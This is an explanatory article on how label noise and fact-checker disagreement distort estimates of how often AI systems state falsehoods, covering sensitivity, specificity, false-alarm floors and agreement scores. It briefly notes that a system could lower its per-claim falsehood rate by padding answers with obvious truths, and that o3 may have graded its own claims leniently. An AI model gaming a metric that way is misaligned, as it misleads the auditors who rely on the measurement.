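# Fact-checker disagreement and label noise in estimates of how often AI systems state falsehoods

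## How a falsehood rate is measured and where wrong labels enter

The falsehood rate of an AI system is the share of its factual claims that are false. To estimate it, an auditor samples the system's responses, picks out the claims in them and has people or an automated judge label each one true or false. An automated judge is a language model that checks another model's claims. Both people and automated judges make mistakes, and even careful people continue to disagree about some claims. Label noise means all the differences between the labels and the truth. A little label noise hardly matters when a system gets one claim in five wrong, but when it gets one in a few hundred wrong, the noise can be larger than the falsehood rate itself.

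Developers publish such rates when they release models. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims its model gpt-5-thinking made on ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing on, were incorrect, against 12.7% for the older o3. By December OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put GPT-5.2 Thinking, again with browsing, below 1% in each of five subject areas, among them tax, law and current news. (A system card is the document on safety and performance that a developer issues with a model.)

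Regulators may also come to want falsehood rates. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed that certifying bodies test AI systems for truthfulness before release and that other bodies rule on complaints afterwards. Its target was narrower than all falsehoods. It focused on "negligent" ones, which AI systems of the time could have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. It suggested measuring the average number of these per claim, among other measures, and discussed a system that produces one on every thousandth input. Anyone who grants or withdraws a certificate based on rates that low needs to know how much of the measured rate is due to fact-checkers' wrong labels.

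Suppose an auditor checks 5,000 claims from an AI system, and 30 of them (0.6%) are in fact false. The auditor does not know how many are false or which ones. We will call this the example audit.

### From responses to a count of flags

The auditor starts by collecting responses, and the choice of prompts determines which rate is measured. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, so its figures are meant to reflect what users meet in practice. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead took conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and ran the new model on them. It counted how often a response contained any error and how often the model repeated the flagged error. Astra did better on both counts than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these conversations tend to draw errors, and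 OpenAI warns that the rates do not represent those in production, which it expects to be much lower.

So the Astra test can compare two models on hard cases, but it cannot estimate how often either one states falsehoods. Even the comparison needs some caution, because a test set built from the failures of older models is probably harder for those models than for a new one. OpenAI makes much the same point in the same card about its jailbreak tests (prompts meant to trick a model past its safety training). The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune (2026) that the card gives barely any detail on the hallucination test and omits even the number of items. Without that number, a reader cannot work out how much of a difference between models might be due to chance.

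Next, a person or, more often, a language model splits the text into single checkable claims, since one sentence can contain several. The annotation guidelines of *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a collection of hand-checked chatbot answers, call the choice of how finely to split subjective. They tell annotators not to split too finely, for example by making the year and the day of the Capitol riot separate claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that this choice affects the score because the number of claims is the denominator. If a finer splitter cut each of the 4,970 true claims in the example audit in two and left the 30 false ones whole, the true falsehood rate would drop from 0.6% to 0.3% with no change in the text.

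Splitters also damage claims. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes pieces too small to keep the context a checker needs, and others whose meaning changes during splitting. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) includes the fragment "Louis, Missouri, was an influential poet", apparently from a sentence broken at the full stop in "St. Louis". A checker may well mark that fragment false, and the error would then be counted against the system that wrote the biography.

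The opposite error is harder to notice. Yen altered a year in each of 176 short biographies and had a small language model split them into claims. When the instruction allowed the model to correct mistakes, it restored the original year in 108 of the 170 claims that included the year, which removed the planted falsehood before any checker could see it. Under a neutral instruction, it did this in only 4 of 186 such claims, so an auditor who thinks of the problem can easily fix it by changing the instruction.

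The damage seems small in ordinary use. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 segments of veterinary answers and found problems in 11, mostly minor; correcting them by hand moved the score by an average of 0.006 over the whole sample. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found 13 that made no sense out of context and one that misstated the response. These results are reassuring for a system with a 10% falsehood rate. But in the example audit, one misstatement per 410 claims would mean about 12 misstated claims alongside 30 false ones, though a single case is weak evidence for any rate.

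The checker next needs evidence to judge the claims. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models documents picked by human annotators instead of documents returned by a search, and the accuracy of the verdicts rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four datasets. Poor evidence can be worse than none. On climate claims from social media, the same two models did 24 and 19 points worse with the retrieved documents than with the claim alone, and a newer closed model also lost accuracy with retrieved evidence. Sometimes the source itself is wrong, so a checker who reads it correctly gives a wrong verdict.

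A judge that lacks evidence can mark a false claim as true, as well as a true one as false. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an automated judge working from memory accepted as a well-documented fact that Steve Carell had voiced a part that was really Johnny Depp's. It reversed the verdict after reading search results.

The next step is the verdict, which can be wrong even when the search has found the right passage. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and the automated judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", so the false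 claim was not flagged despite the evidence against it.

Checkers can also interpret the rubric, the written rules for giving verdicts, in different ways. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 errors that automated checkers made on claims drawn from scientific papers. In 83, the checker had the right passage but withheld the label "supported" because a fine detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. Another 54 occurred because the search missed the right passage. The remaining 13 had other causes, including faulty reasoning.

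The auditor decides how to count a claim that has too little evidence to judge. Wang and colleagues merge their finer labels into "supported" and "not supported" for their main experiment, which is reasonable for comparing checkers. But a falsehood rate based on those merged labels would count a true claim as false whenever the search found no evidence. From here on, "flag" means a verdict that a claim is false, so a verdict of "not enough information" does not count as a flag.

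Last, the auditor chooses what to count, such as incorrect claims or responses that contain a major one. OpenAI's chart for gpt-5-thinking gives 4.5% of claims incorrect and 4.8% of responses with at least one major incorrect claim; for o3 the figures are 12.7% and 22.0%. The gpt-5-thinking responses averaged 7.2 correct claims each, so 4.5% works out to about one wrong claim for every three responses, while only about one response in 21 contained a major one. Most of the wrong claims must therefore have been either minor or concentrated in a few responses. Evans and colleagues noted that a system can lower its per-claim rate by padding its answers with obvious truths.

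### True rate, measured rate and the four outcomes

Every checked claim falls into one of four cells. The table shows them for the example audit, with a checker who flags 85% of false claims and 1% of true claims. The entries include decimals because they are averages over many hypothetical repetitions of the audit.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | correct flag: 25.5 | false alarm: 49.7 | 75.2 |
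| **Not flagged** | missed falsehood: 4.5 | correctly passed: 4,920.3 | 4,924.8 |
| **Total** | 30 | 4,970 | 5,000 |

The definitions can be read off the table:

- The true falsehood rate, π, is the share of claims that are in fact false: 30 / 5,000 = 0.6%.
- The measured rate, p, is the share of claims that the checker flagged: 75.2 / 5,000, or about 1.5%.
- Sensitivity, Se, is the probability that the checker flags a false claim: 25.5 / 30 = 0.85.
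- Specificity, Sp, is the probability that the checker does not flag a true claim: 4,920.3 / 4,970 = 0.99. The false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp, here 0.01.

The auditor sees only the row totals, about 75 flagged claims and 4,925 unflagged ones, and can't see how many claims in each row are false. In this example, the share of claims flagged is two and a half times the true falsehood rate.

Sensitivity and specificity come from medical testing, where a positive result means that the test found the disease. Here the checker is testing for falsehood, so, confusingly, a "positive" is a claim that the checker marked *false*, and a "false positive" (or false alarm) is a true claim marked false. Developers' documents use the term in the corresponding sense. When OpenAI manually reviewed the failures in a GPT-5.2 test on images and self-harm, it found false positives, meaning acceptable responses that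 the grader had wrongly failed.

### Sampling error and label error

Checking 5,000 claims instead of everything the system ever writes brings in sampling error: another 5,000 would contain a few more falsehoods or a few less. Its usual measure is the standard error of a proportion,

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where n is the number of claims checked. With p = 1.5% and n = 5,000 this comes to 0.17 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 1.8%. (The formula treats claims as independent. Claims from one response tend to stand or fall together, so the honest interval is somewhat wider.)

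Evans and colleagues estimated that testing a system with one negligent falsehood per 1,000 inputs would require at least thousands of inputs. They concluded that this was too many for people to evaluate by hand, so at least part of the checking would have to be automatic. A test of only 1,000 inputs would find no falsehoods from such a system more than a third of the time.

If the auditor checks 500,000 claims with the same checker, the interval tightens to between 1.47% and 1.54%, but the true rate is still 0.6%. Label error, the gap between p and π caused by wrong verdicts, depends on how the checker treats true and false claims, not on how many claims it checks. A bigger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the narrower interval may make the result look more trustworthy. A published margin of error based only on sample size doesn't account for label error.

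### Slips, systematic errors and disputes

What an auditor can do about wrong labels depends on their cause. Some are slips, errors that may not recur when the same request is repeated. Pavlíček and colleagues sent an automated judge the same 293 requests twice, with settings that should have made its replies repeatable, and 20 verdicts changed. Accuracy changed by only one claim on each of the three datasets, because about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Repeating each request several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of this variation. Slips can still raise the measured falsehood rate, because when nearly all claims are true and nearly all verdicts are right, almost any slip turns a correct pass into a false alarm.

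Systematic errors shift results in the same direction every time. The validation rules in the Pavlíček study could only change a definite verdict to "not enough information", and on one dataset of real-world claims they lowered accuracy by six points. With the easiest evidence collections, 34 claims that were clearly true or false ended up with that label. The judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them; it had abstained on 15, and the rules had overturned its verdict on the other 18. The main judge was a small open model, so the exact numbers will not carry over to stronger ones, but ten judges from eight model families showed both effects to some degree. A majority vote over repeated runs does not remove these errors, because every run passes through the same rules. The auditor has to compare a sample of verdicts with trusted labels, meaning verdicts reliable enough to be treated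 as the truth, and then either change the rubric or correct the rate.

That remedy, too, fails when people disagree about the truth itself. When Usmanova and colleagues sorted the errors of their checking systems, they needed a category for debatable cases, separate from the systems' real errors and the annotators' mistakes. Evans and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. A second opinion or a better search will not settle which was meant. The auditor can fix the meaning of such a claim in advance or report the claim separately.

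## Why false alarms can outnumber real falsehoods when the true rate is near zero

A measured falsehood rate counts every flag, whether the flagged claim is false or true. False claims make up a share π of all claims, and the checker flags a fraction Se of them, so correct flags come to π·Se. True claims make up the other 1 − π, and the checker flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those, so false alarms come to (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Adding the two gives the measured rate:

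p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

In the example audit, the checker flags 0.006 × 0.85 + 0.994 × 0.01 of the claims, or about 0.51% + 0.99% = 1.50%. About two in three of these flags are wrong, even though the checker gives the right verdict on 98.9% of all claims. The audit contains about 166 true claims for every false one, so a 1% error rate on true claims produces about 1.7 false alarms on average for every 0.85 correct flags.

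Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the equation to automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They trace the usual correction, which solves the equation for π, to a 1978 paper on medical screening. (They count correct answers as positives, so their "sensitivity" is our specificity, and vice versa.) *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same equation and adds that it covers judges that pick the better of two answers.

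### A floor under the measured rate

Rearranging the terms makes the two kinds of error easier to compare:

p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1)

The measured rate p is a linear function of the true rate π, with intercept 1 − Sp and slope Se + Sp − 1. For the example checker, p = 1% + 0.84π, so a system that never stated a falsehood would still have a measured rate of 1%.

If a checker has perfect specificity, the measured rate is π·Se, so low sensitivity lowers it by the same factor at any true rate. The example checker would then put a true rate of 0.6% at 0.51%, and a checker that missed half of all falsehoods would put it at 0.3%. False alarms instead add a nearly fixed amount. One percentage point matters little when the true rate is 20%, but it is larger than a true rate of 0.6%. If the example checker improved until it caught all 30 false claims but kept the same false-alarm rate, its measured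 rate would rise to 1.59%, even further from the true rate.

Content moderation has the same problem, because most content breaks no rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. A language model labels a fresh sample every day. To study its errors they use the measured-rate equation in relative form:

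(p − π)/π = (1 − Sp)/π − (2 − Se − Sp)

Missed violations can lower the estimate only to zero, a relative error of −100%, but the false-alarm term, (1 − Sp)/π, grows without limit as π approaches zero. If 0.1% of views violate a policy, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives an estimate of 0.19%, which is 90% too high. About half of its flags are wrong. These figures are calculated from the equation, and outsiders can't check them against Pinterest's data because the company keeps its real rates confidential. Pinterest does act on this risk. It tunes its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum, and it treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until someone has rechecked the labels.

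A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve, even for people. Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers against labels settled by policy experts, and reported each labeller's results relative to those of a single trained human reviewer. In one policy area, a majority vote over three language-model verdicts had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below the reviewer's. A rate cannot be negative, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable items. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 1.3% in the other policy area. The test items may well have been harder than everyday content, so these minimums might not apply to the content people ordinarily view.

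The floor of false alarms also matters to anyone who uses flags as trusted labels for testing another checker. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for radiology, with a language model labeling written reports and those labels used to grade a diagnostic model. The simulation assumed that 10% of 10,000 patients had the disease, that the diagnostic model was perfect, and that the labels caught every case but had a specificity of 90%. The labels therefore marked 1,000 sick patients and 900 healthy ones as diseased. Because the perfect model correctly classified those 900 as healthy, it seemed to detect only about 53% of cases. (The paper's abstract pairs this figure with a specificity of 95%, which would give 69%.) In the example audit, a perfect second checker graded against the first one's 75 flags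 would seem to catch only 34% of falsehoods.

### The crossover between overstating and understating

Missed falsehoods lower the measured rate and false alarms raise it, so the direction of the overall error depends on which are more numerous. They are equal in number when (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = π(1 − Se). Solving for π gives the crossover:

π* = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

For the example checker, π* is 0.01/0.16, or 6.25%. The checker overstates how often the system is wrong when the true rate is below 6.25% and understates it when the true rate is higher. At 6.25%, the measured rate is correct because about 47 missed falsehoods cancel about 47 false alarms, even though the checker got about 94 verdicts wrong.

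The table applies the example checker to 5,000 claims at several true rates. As before, the counts are averages over many repetitions.

| True rate π | False claims | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured rate p | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 850 | 40 | 17.8% | 4% |
| 6.25% | 312.5 | 265.6 | 46.9 | 6.25% | 15% |
| 1% | 50 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 1.84% | 54% |
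| 0.6% | 30 | 25.5 | 49.7 | 1.50% | 66% |
| 0.3% | 15 | 12.8 | 49.9 | 1.25% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 4.3 | 50.0 | 1.08% | 92% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1.00% | 100% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, while the number of correct flags falls from 850 to none. False alarms outnumber correct flags once the true rate drops below about 1.2%, and a developer who reads the flagged claims will then mostly find false alarms. Between 1.2% and the crossover at 6.25%, the measured rate is still too high, but most of the flagged claims really are false.

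The crossover depends only on the ratio between the two error rates. A checker that halved both error rates would have the same crossover of 6.25%, but it would overstate by less, reporting a true rate of 0.6% as 1.05%. To lower the crossover to 0.6% with the same sensitivity, the original checker would have to flag no more than about one true claim in 1,100 as false.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Its estimated error rate matches the true rate only when 25% of answers are incorrect. Systems that get more than 75% of their answers right look worse than they are, and systems that get fewer right look better.

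### Small improvements and unequal false alarms

Suppose a developer halves the true falsehood rate in the example audit, from 0.6% to 0.3%. The measured rate falls by only one sixth, from 1.50% to 1.25%. With 5,000 claims in each audit, the standard error of the difference is 0.23 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the 0.25-point drop. A perfect checker would report a drop of 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.13, which most statisticians would accept as real.

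The problem is worse for a certifying body that wants to enforce a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the measured rate, using the straight line above: (1 − Sp) + α(Se + Sp − 1). If the limit is one false claim in a thousand, about the level Evans and colleagues discussed, the example checker gives a measured rate of 1.084% for a system exactly at the limit and 1.000% for a flawless one. Telling the two apart takes roughly 90,000 claims, compared with about 3,000 if the checker were perfect. These figures assume the usual standards of a 5% risk of passing a system at the limit and an 80% chance of passing a flawless one. The larger sample is useful only if the body knows the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

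When an auditor compares two systems, false alarms cancel out if the checker raises them equally often on both. But suppose that a new model's true rate of falsehoods is 0.25%, half the old model's 0.5%, and that something about its style raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.25%. Both models then have a measured rate of 1.50%, so the measurements don't show the improvement.

OpenAI may have encountered this problem when an automated evaluation on typical ChatGPT prompts suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The company believes that its procedure for removing identifying details from the conversations may cause false alarms in this category, and that these may affect the two models differently. This could plausibly happen when a response fits the original conversation but not the edited one. The card does not establish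 whether the increase was real, and OpenAI said it would investigate further.

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector of hallucinations in financial text with human consensus labels on a small validation set. For the most overt kind of hallucination, the detector's false-alarm rate was 13%, and six of its seven false alarms were on the base model, before fine-tuning. That model had copied figures correctly from the source, but in a form such as "$X million" that the detector did not match. For subtler hallucinations, eight of nine false alarms were on the same model, which had paraphrased the source faithfully. These counts are small, but anyone who used the raw flags to judge whether fine-tuning had reduced hallucination would have been partly comparing formats.

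The harm false alarms do also depends on what causes them. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest review false alarms, they usually find material close to the policy line, so an inflated rate still reflects a worse experience for users. A fact-checker might similarly flag statements that are true but badly misleading, whereas a false alarm over the formatting of a dollar amount wouldn't indicate a problem for users.

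### From claims to whole responses

Many published rates count responses that contain at least one error, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims in a response. If a response makes ten claims, all true, and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the response has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being counted as containing a falsehood. With twenty true claims, the chance is 18%.

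The 9.6% figure assumes that false alarms on different claims are independent. If the checker always flagged either all ten claims in a response or none, for example because it misread the question, it would flag only 1% of flawless responses. If no response ever had more than one false alarm, it would flag 10%, so 9.6% is close to the worst case. Format errors like those in the financial study tend to cluster, which lowers the figure.

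Real falsehoods also accumulate as a response gets longer, so the share of responses containing one depends heavily on how much a system writes. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. It found that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. A noisy checker further raises the measured error rate of longer responses, because it can wrongly flag each additional true claim.

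Counting only major errors, as OpenAI did for gpt-5-thinking, can limit how false alarms accumulate across the claims in a response. The model's responses averaged 7.2 correct claims. If the grader had wrongly found a major error in 1% of true claims, independently, it would have marked about 7% of error-free responses as wrong. OpenAI's measured rate across all responses was 4.8%, so the false-alarm rate for major errors must have been below 1% per claim, unless the false alarms were clustered in the same responses.

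### The cap on false alarms

The same reasoning works for any low measured rate. False alarms are only a part of all flags, so (1 − π)(1 − Sp) cannot exceed p, and therefore:

1 − Sp ≤ p / (1 − π)

When falsehoods are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the false-alarm rate can be at most slightly higher than the measured rate. The auditor can calculate this limit without trusted labels, using only a rough upper limit on π and a sample large enough to estimate p precisely.

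The cap is useful because developers rarely publish their graders' error rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* acknowledges that the models used to detect errors may have made errors themselves, but doesn't say how many. The cap can be calculated for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes tests on prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's older model o3 listed the claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten, with web access, and marked each as true, false or unsure. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking had measured hallucination rates of 0.7% and 0.8% on the two LongFact sets and 1.0% on FActScore. If no more than 5% of the claims were really false, o3 wrongly flagged at most 0.74%, 0.84% and 1.05% of the true ones.

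A specificity of 99%, as in the example audit, is therefore realistic for a strong automated judge on material of this kind. Even so, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking remains uncertain, because false alarms could account for all of the measured 0.7% to 1.0%. False alarms matter less for o3 as the tested system, whose measured rates on the same three sets were 4.5%, 5.1% and 5.7%. If the judge wrongly flagged true claims at the same rate for both models, false alarms explain at most about one percentage point of those figures. That assumption may not hold, because o3 was checking its own claims and may have been more lenient with them.

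A low measured rate does not show that the checker misses few falsehoods. A checker that approved everything would report 0% for any system. A checker that raised no false alarms but caught only one falsehood in ten would report 0.7% for a system whose true rate was 7%. To rule out such errors, the auditor needs to know how often the checker catches false claims, and an audit of a very reliable system supplies few false claims to measure this with.

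### Automated judges compared with human labels

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compares automated judges with human annotators on 11 collections of claims written by people and by many different AI systems. Each claim was paired with a source document, and the annotators had marked whether the document supported it. Five automated judges then did the same: two OpenAI models (GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo) and three smaller open models built for the task. A claim that its document doesn't support may still be true, so "error rate" here means the share of unsupported claims.

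The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and many of the tested systems are older, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current ones. But some of the tested systems already had very low error rates, because summarising a news article is easy. On one set of summaries, the annotators found error rates of 0.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4-turbo, used as a judge, came close, with estimates of 1.5% and 1.6% respectively. GPT-3.5-turbo as a judge gave 4.9% and 5.1%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small open model, gave 7.7% and 7.4%. MiniCheck-RoBERTa therefore overstated GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate more than ninefold, and its estimates did not reproduce the difference that the annotators found between the two systems.

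On a set of answers to questions, the human annotators found 0.6% of GPT-4's claims unsupported, while the five judges found between 3.2% and 13.9% unsupported. At the level of whole responses, the annotators' rate was 0.8% and the judges' rates ranged from 4.8% to 18.8%.

At high error rates, judges usually understate the rate instead of overstating it. In one collection, annotators marked between 67% and 79% of each system's claims as unsupported, and all five judges gave every system a lower figure. The crossover, the true rate at which false alarms and misses cancel out, can differ greatly between judges. In a set of summaries of media interviews, annotators put all six systems at about 19% to 20%. GPT-4-turbo flagged only 3.7% of supported claims but missed 59% of unsupported ones, so its crossover was about 6% and it understated every system's rate. MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 25% of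 supported claims and missed 37% of unsupported ones, so its crossover was about 40% and it overstated every rate. Yet the two had nearly the same balanced accuracy (68.5% and 68.8%), which is the average of sensitivity and specificity that the benchmark uses to rank judges.

An auditor of a very reliable system should pay little attention to balanced accuracy when choosing a checker. The example checker, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%, has a balanced accuracy of 92%. A checker with those two figures swapped has the same balanced accuracy, but it would give a measured rate of 15.5% when the true rate is 0.6%.

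In the published numbers, one judge's false-alarm rate also varies widely between systems. On the question-answering set, GPT-4-turbo wrongly flagged 16.9% of supported claims across all six systems. But it flagged only 3.2% of GPT-4's claims in total, so its false-alarm rate on them was at most about 3.2%, even if every flag was wrong. For Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, the annotators found 3.6% of claims unsupported and the judge flagged 21.0%. Even if it caught every unsupported claim, it wrongly flagged at least 18% of the supported ones. An auditor who measured the false-alarm rate on Llama's answers and assumed the same rate for GPT-4's would expect several times as many false alarms as the total number of flags the judge raised on GPT-4's claims.

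Godbole and Jia's partial explanation is that the judges relied heavily on shared wording and tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document freely. Systems that copy closely would then get fewer false alarms than systems that paraphrase, regardless of accuracy.

All of these comparisons treat the human labels as correct, which Godbole and Jia acknowledge as a limitation. This assumption matters most for the most reliable systems. Where annotators marked only 0.6% of claims as unsupported, if they had missed a few dozen others among several thousand claims, the true rate would be about twice the measured one, and some of the judges' apparent false alarms would be correct flags.

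## How often fact-checkers disagree and what agreement scores show

Researchers who treat human labels as correct usually justify this by having two people check the same claims separately and reporting how well their verdicts match. These scores are easy to misread because the same two checkers can score high on one set of claims and low on another, and because two checkers who always agree can both be wrong.

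### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict. Suppose the auditor in the example audit hires a second checker with the same error rates as the first (a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%), whose mistakes are independent of the first checker's. Averaged over many repetitions, their verdicts on the 5,000 claims come out as follows:

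| | Second checker flags | Second checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First checker flags** | 22.2 | 53.0 | 75.2 |
| **First checker passes** | 53.0 | 4,871.8 | 4,924.8 |
| **Total** | 75.2 | 4,924.8 | 5,000 |

The two agree on 22.2 + 4,871.8 = 4,894 claims, or 97.9%. But they would agree on nearly as many without reading a word. Two people who each flagged 1.5% of the claims at random would both pass almost everything, and so would agree 97.0% of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a score that discounts this chance agreement:

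κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect from two checkers who keep their flag rates but hand out their flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the table above, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Raw agreement: pₒ = 4,894 / 5,000 = 0.9788.
2. Chance agreement: each checker flags 75.2 / 5,000 = 0.01504 of the claims. By chance both would flag 0.01504² = 0.0002 of them and both would pass 0.98496² = 0.9701, so pₑ = 0.9704 (before rounding).
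3. Kappa: κ = (0.9788 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704) = 0.0084 / 0.0296 = 0.28.

Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the study of media content, is calculated from disagreement instead: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha can handle more than two checkers, missing verdicts, and graded scales, on which "true" against "mostly true" is a smaller disagreement than "true" against "false". For two checkers with equal flag rates and only two possible verdicts, it is almost identical to kappa. In the example, the observed disagreement is 2.12% and the expected disagreement is 2.96%, so alpha is also 0.28.

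### The prevalence effect

If the same two checkers rate 5,000 claims of which half are false, they disagree on 687 claims instead of 106, yet their kappa rises from 0.28 to 0.72. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, 0.28 is "fair" agreement and 0.72 is "substantial".

| | Half the claims false | 0.6% of the claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86.3% | 97.9% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 51.0% | 97.0% |
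| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Chance that a claim one checker flags is also flagged by the other | 84% | 29% |

Only the share of false claims has changed. When nearly every claim is true, chance agreement is 97.0%, and the checkers can improve on it by at most three percentage points. A few dozen stray flags remove most of that margin. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect for medical diagnoses in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). Because of it, nobody can compare kappas from two studies without knowing how common falsehoods were in each.

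Kilem Gwet responded with a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet reasoned that checkers agree by luck only on cases where they guess, and that checkers who give nearly all claims the same verdict cannot be guessing often. Gwet's score, AC1 (2008), has the same form as kappa but sets pₑ = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average flag rate. In the example audit, this lowers chance agreement from 97% to 3% and gives an AC1 of 0.98.

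That resolves the paradox but creates another problem for an audit of a very reliable system. Two people who each flagged 1.5% of claims at random would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.97. An auditor who saw only AC1 could hardly tell them from the two competent checkers. Although kappa is sensitive to prevalence, its low value in the example also reflects real disagreement, since the checkers disagreed on 106 claims and both flagged only 22. The last row of the table shows this more directly. In a companion article of the same year, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. When both checkers flag equally often, their index for positive verdicts equals the figure in that row.

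Kappa is also unstable when flags are rare. Validation samples often contain a few hundred claims. A random sample of 300 claims from the example audit would contain, on average, about six that only one checker flagged and one or two that both flagged. About a quarter of such samples would contain no claim that both checkers flagged, and kappa would then be zero or slightly negative.

A larger sample fixes the instability, but no agreement score reveals the checkers' sensitivity and specificity, which determine the error in a falsehood rate. A second pair of checkers might never flag a true claim but catch only 29.5% of false ones. If they checked 5,000 claims, of which 5.1% were false, they would also both flag 22.2 claims on average and disagree on 106. Their table would match the first pair's in every cell, so their raw agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 would match too. Both pairs would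 put the falsehood rate at 1.5%, but the true rate is 0.6% for the first pair's claims and 5.1% for the second's.

Both examples assume that the checkers err independently. If they misread the rubric in the same way or rely on the same faulty web page, they agree on the wrong verdict and the score goes up. An automated judge that always gave the same verdict on the same claim would have a kappa of 1 with a copy of itself, even if two in three of its flags were false alarms.

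If every claim has a single right verdict, at least one checker is wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In the example audit, the checkers disagree on 2.12% of claims, so they get at least 1.06% wrong on average, or 53 claims each. The actual figure is 54. From the disagreement rate alone, an auditor could tell that each checker's wrong verdicts might outnumber the real falsehoods.

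### Professional fact-checkers on public claims

*Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact's verdicts with those of the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential race. Both outlets had rated only about one in ten of the statements. Kappa for those statements was 0.52, which Lim considered well below what social scientists accept when they code data. The outlets agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less often on statements in the middle of the scale, where politicians' wording tends to be ambiguous.

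Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger collection. They gathered 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site known for investigating internet rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. A text-similarity method, which they tuned on the pairs that Lim had matched by hand, found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%. The two outlets gave 521 of these (69.6%) the same rating. The researchers then read through the other 228 and attributed them to the following causes:

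| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more labels | 98 | Snopes can rate a claim "Miscaptioned" or "Scam" |
| Different focus | 59 | A 21% pay rise for Congress: "False" at Snopes, "Mostly False" at PolitiFact, which took into account that office budgets had grown |
| Not quite the same claim | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot (true); only one did (false) |
| Different dates | 13 | A rumour about the rapper DMX and a vaccine: "Unproven", then "False" three days later |
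| Contradiction | 1 | What Ben Carson had written about voter fraud: "Mostly True" against "Mostly False" |

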